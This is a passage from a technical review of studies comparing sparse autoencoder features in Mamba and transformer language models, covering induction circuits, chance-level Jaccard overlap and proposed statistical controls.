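Mamba's latents match Pythia's slightly better than they match those of RWKV, the other recurrent model. They even match Pythia's latents better than the retrained Pythia's do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple latents, which are easier to match. The right upper reference for Mamba's scores would be a comparison with a second Mamba, which they did not test. In their earlier preprint, they suggested that poorer SAE training might explain RWKV's lower scores.

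The gap between architectures is more stable than the correlations themselves:

| Setting | Mamba | Retrained Pythia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.044 |
| Half the L1 penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.044 |
| Twice the L1 penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.046 |
| Twice as many latents | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.032 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.037 |
| Computer code as text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.037 |
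| OpenWebText as text | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.055 |

The preprint ran its main experiment on OpenWebText, so its correlation of 0.74 and the final paper's 0.681 were measured on different text. The penalty and the type of SAE also change the correlation, so a single value such as 0.68 is hard to interpret without the reference value.

### Simple latents match best

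A latent that fires on one particular token is easy to match. Wang and colleagues inspected pairs by hand and found that those with correlations near 1 mostly respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Pairs with correlations between about 0.3 and 0.8 are often more complex. The two latents may share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples, as in pair 1 above. Most latents in pairs with correlations below 0.2 had no recognisable meaning.

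They then had GPT-4o rate each latent's complexity from its ten strongest examples, and simpler latents again had higher correlations. However, the ratings are noisy. The R² between human and GPT-4o ratings was only 0.29 for 64 latents, equivalent to a correlation of 0.54, and 0.17 for 32 ratings of how consistent a latent's examples were. One pair of latents also appears in two of the paper's figures with different correlations, once as an example of a shared concept of "being" and once among the uninterpretable pairs, so at least one of the labels must be wrong.

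A low correlation doesn't show that a feature is unique to one architecture, because a complex feature can have a low correlation even when both models represent it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is why they failed to find any such feature, so their results don't show that none exist.

The comparison also lacks a control for the high scores of simple latents. Heap and colleagues found single-word latents in untrained transformers too, so a Pythia latent for "the" might have a good match even in an untrained Mamba. The random SAE in the baseline doesn't test this, because its latents were not fitted to anything. Running the search on an SAE trained on an untrained Mamba's activations would show how much of the 0.681 comes from the text alone.

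The correspondence between layers is better evidence that the similarity is learned. The best match for a latent in Pythia's layer l is usually near Mamba's layer 2l, which is at the same relative depth. Correlations are lower in deeper layers, where latents are more complex. When Mamba's latents are matched to Pythia's instead, those in Mamba's first seven layers mostly match latents in Pythia's first three, so Mamba seems to use slightly more of its depth for simple features.

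All of these SAEs take residual stream activations as input. Two models can pass similar information to their next layers while storing information from earlier tokens very differently, so the comparison provides little evidence about the recurrent state.

### The same task, one token later

Wang and colleagues studied the memory separately, using a task called induction. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, the model should predict B next. A transformer does this with two attention heads. One copies information about A to the position of B, and the other uses that information at the second A to find B.

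To find the equivalent in Mamba, they changed A or B in a second copy of the text and inserted selected activations from the run on that copy into the run on the original. They measured the change in the logit of B, the model's raw score for that token before it computes probabilities. Each test used 128 random sequences, with the two As between 8 and 128 tokens apart.

| Replaced in layer 17 | Token changed | Change in the logit of B |
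|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state just before the second A | B | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Input to the recurrence at B | B | −0.01 to 0 |
| Input to the recurrence one token after B | B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Input to the convolution at B | B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Input to the convolution at A | A | −8.3 to −11.4 |

The convolution combines A and B, and layer 17 writes the result to its state one token after B. When A appears again, the model can retrieve B from the state. The convolution has the same function as the transformer's first attention head. Wang and colleagues call the delay the off-by-one motif and found it again in a task of choosing between two names. They don't know why the delay occurs, since the convolution could already combine A and B at B.

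The evidence for layer 17 is strong because its effect is large at every distance, but the role of the other layers is less settled. Wang and colleagues name layer 20 as the next most important, with changes of −0.7 to −2.0, but layer 12 has a larger effect at distances of 64 and 128 (−2.2 and −1.9). At a distance of 32, replacing one input changes the logit by −16.8, while replacing the whole state changes it by −8.7. Wang and colleagues don't explain this difference, though each test used new random sequences and let the change spread along different paths.

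Replacing information in layer 20's state lowers the score of the correct answer, so the layer helps with this task. This fits poorly with Sunku Mohan and colleagues' claim that removing layer 20 improves the model, although the layer could help with induction and hurt performance on other tasks.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between the two circuits is a qualitative judgement. It also isn't evidence about SAE latents, because the experiments replaced whole states and inputs. But the delay matters for future SAEs on Mamba's writes. A latent for B would fire one token later than its counterpart in a transformer, so matching them on the same token could give an overlap of zero. Researchers should also try shifting one model's activation record by a token or two.

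### The claim that 99.98% of latents align

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) used Jaccard overlap instead of correlation to compare SAE latents from the residual streams halfway through Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M, on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. The Mamba SAE had 12,288 latents and the Pythia SAE had 32,768. Any activation above zero counted as firing. For each Mamba latent, the paper called the Pythia latent with the highest overlap its twin.

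| Category | Best overlap | Mamba latents |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Above 0.35 | 12,285 |
| Grey Matter | 0.28 to 0.35 | 2 |
| Alien | Below 0.25 | 1 |

They interpret this as preliminary support for the hypothesis that different models learn the same features. But they chose the cut-offs after seeing that the best overlaps all lie between 0.234 and 0.412. Raising the cut-off for alignment from 0.35 to 0.42 would reduce the aligned share from 99.98% to zero.

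An overlap of 0.35 is also not especially close. If two latents with this overlap fire equally often, each is active on 52% of the tokens on which the other fires. For the best pair in the study, the figure would be only 58%. It is surprising that no pair did better, since both models should have latents for common single tokens, and many of the correlations Wang and colleagues found were above 0.95.

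The lower end of the range is also surprising. A dead latent has zero overlap with everything, so none of the 12,288 latents can be dead, and even the one that fires least often must have a reasonable match. If nearly all of an SAE's latents fired very often, they would produce this pattern without any shared features.

### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose a Mamba latent fires on a share p of tokens and an unrelated Pythia latent fires on a share q. Both fire on a share pq, and at least one fires on a share p + q − pq, so their expected overlap is

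J₀ = pq / (p + q − pq).

If they fire equally often, this simplifies to p / (2 − p).

| Firing rate of the Mamba latent | Chance overlap if Pythia's latent fires equally often | Chance overlap if Pythia's latent fires on 90% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.099 |
| 38% | 0.235 | 0.365 |
| 52% | 0.351 | 0.492 |

A Jaccard overlap of 0.35 between two latents would be strong evidence of a match at a firing rate of 1%, where it is about 70 times the chance level, but at 52% it equals the chance level. Unlike Jaccard overlap, correlation has an expected value of zero for unrelated latents at any firing rate.

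Searching for the best match makes the problem worse, because J₀ always rises with q. If no latent has a real counterpart, the search will tend to return the Pythia latents that fire most often. One Pythia latent that fires on nearly every token could be the best match for thousands of Mamba latents, and each overlap would be close to the Mamba latent's firing rate. The published range would then mean only that Mamba's latents fire on 23% to 41% of tokens.

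This would require a very poor SAE. At an average firing rate of 38%, about 4,700 of its 12,288 latents would be active on each token of a 768-dimensional stream. That is possible if the L1 penalty was too weak or training was too short, particularly since tiny activations count as firing. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report firing rates, L0 or reconstruction error, so readers can't tell whether it happened.

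### The latents said to mark document structure

Nagaraj and colleagues describe the three latents outside the aligned group as signs of how Mamba differs from a transformer. Latent 6888 fires on the "External links" headings near the end of Wikipedia articles, and latent 7378 on slashes in web addresses. They propose that Mamba needs such landmarks to reset its memory because it cannot directly access earlier parts of the document, as a transformer can through attention.

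Latent 6888 does not support the idea of a feature specific to Mamba, although its best overlap with a Pythia latent is 0.3415, just below the cut-off. The meaning of that overlap depends on how often the latent fires. If it fires only on these headings, it might be active on 0.2% of tokens, and the chance overlap with an equally rare latent would be 0.001. Its actual overlap would be about 340 times as high, so Pythia would have a clear counterpart. If it fires much more often, the description fits only its strongest activations.

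To test the claim about resets directly, one could compare the step size Δ on these headings with Δ on other headings and check how much of the earlier state remains. The study doesn't include this measurement.

The third exception, latent 4454, fires on slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish phrase. Its counterpart in Pythia fires on line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated formatting in one latent. They say that latent 4454 also fires on times in tables, but none of the three examples they print shows this.

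A simpler explanation is that the Mamba dictionary has little more than a third as many latents as the transformer dictionary, so it has to combine more features. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that the combination looks too orderly to result from dictionary size alone, but they present the idea only as a hypothesis. It is hard to test on a single pair of models, and the SAE reads the residual stream, whose width is a different limit from the size of the recurrent state.

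### Controls that would settle the question

Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no null distribution, meaning the overlaps to expect if the models shared no features. They suggest building one from random pairs of latents. Random pairs would give too low a baseline, because each published overlap was selected as the highest of 32,768.

A fairer control would shift Pythia's recorded activity relative to Mamba's by whole blocks of 1,024 tokens, the sequence length, so that each Mamba latent is compared with Pythia's activity on different text at the same positions. This preserves firing rates, runs of activity and any dependence on position, but breaks the link through shared text. The search for the best match has to run again on the shifted data. If nearly all latents still exceed 0.35, the 99.98% figure is not evidence of real matches. If the best overlaps fall to about 0.01,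 most of the matches are real.

Matching by firing rate tests only whether a latent's twin is a better match than other Pythia latents that fire equally often. To avoid favouring the twin, one should choose it on 5 million tokens and measure its overlap on the other 5 million. The comparison latents should also come from that second set.

Even without new runs, publishing the firing rates would allow a rough correction:

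(J − J₀) / (1 − J₀).

After this correction, an observed overlap of 0.38 stays at 0.38 if both latents fire on 1% of tokens, but falls to 0.07 if both fire on 50%. A second Mamba SAE trained with a different seed would add an upper reference like the one in the Pythia study. If two SAEs on the same Mamba model overlap by only about 0.4, an overlap of 0.4 between architectures is as much as one could expect.

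### The claim that 5% of features transfer

Sunku Mohan and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion. In an appendix, they report an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and a transformer, a functional similarity of 0.23 and an "architectural equivalence" of 0.57. They also report that only 5% of features are transferable, and conclude that features that look alike often encode different information.

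The paper gives no formulas for these figures. The 0.57 is not the average of the other two, which would be 0.505. The same appendix also gives 78% as a score for consistency across types of text and as the share of features preserved across model sizes, and it is unclear whether these are separate measurements. The paper also doesn't say what the 5% is a share of. It could be about 12 of the autoencoder's 230 outputs, 26 of the 512 atoms or 38 of the 768 dimensions.

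Sunku Mohan and colleagues also used a different transformer, GPT-2 Small trained on WikiText-2, so it differs from their Mamba model in training data as well as architecture. GPT-2's standard tokenizer splits text differently from Mamba's, which makes it difficult to compare activations token by token.

| | Wang and colleagues | Nagaraj and colleagues | Sunku Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
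| Transformer | Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small |
| Layers searched | All | One in each model | Not stated |
| Measure | Correlation of strengths | Overlap of firing | Not defined |
| Chance baseline | Random SAE | None | None reported |
| Main result | Average of 0.681 | 99.98% above 0.35 | 5% transferable |

Transfer can be low even when activations are highly similar. Two latents may both fire on opening brackets, with perfectly correlated activations, while one raises the probability of a closing bracket and the other has no effect on it. A strict definition of transfer might require both a correlation above 0.95 and the same effect on the output. In the data of Wang and colleagues, about a quarter of Pythia's latents meet the first requirement. If a fifth of those also met the second, 5% of the latents would transfer.

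Nobody has measured that second share for Mamba and Pythia, but it could be measured because the models share a vocabulary. For each matched pair, one could remove each latent from its own model and record how the log-probability of every next token changes. The correlation between the two lists of changes would measure functional similarity. Pairs of latents that have the same firing rates but don't match in activity would provide the baseline.
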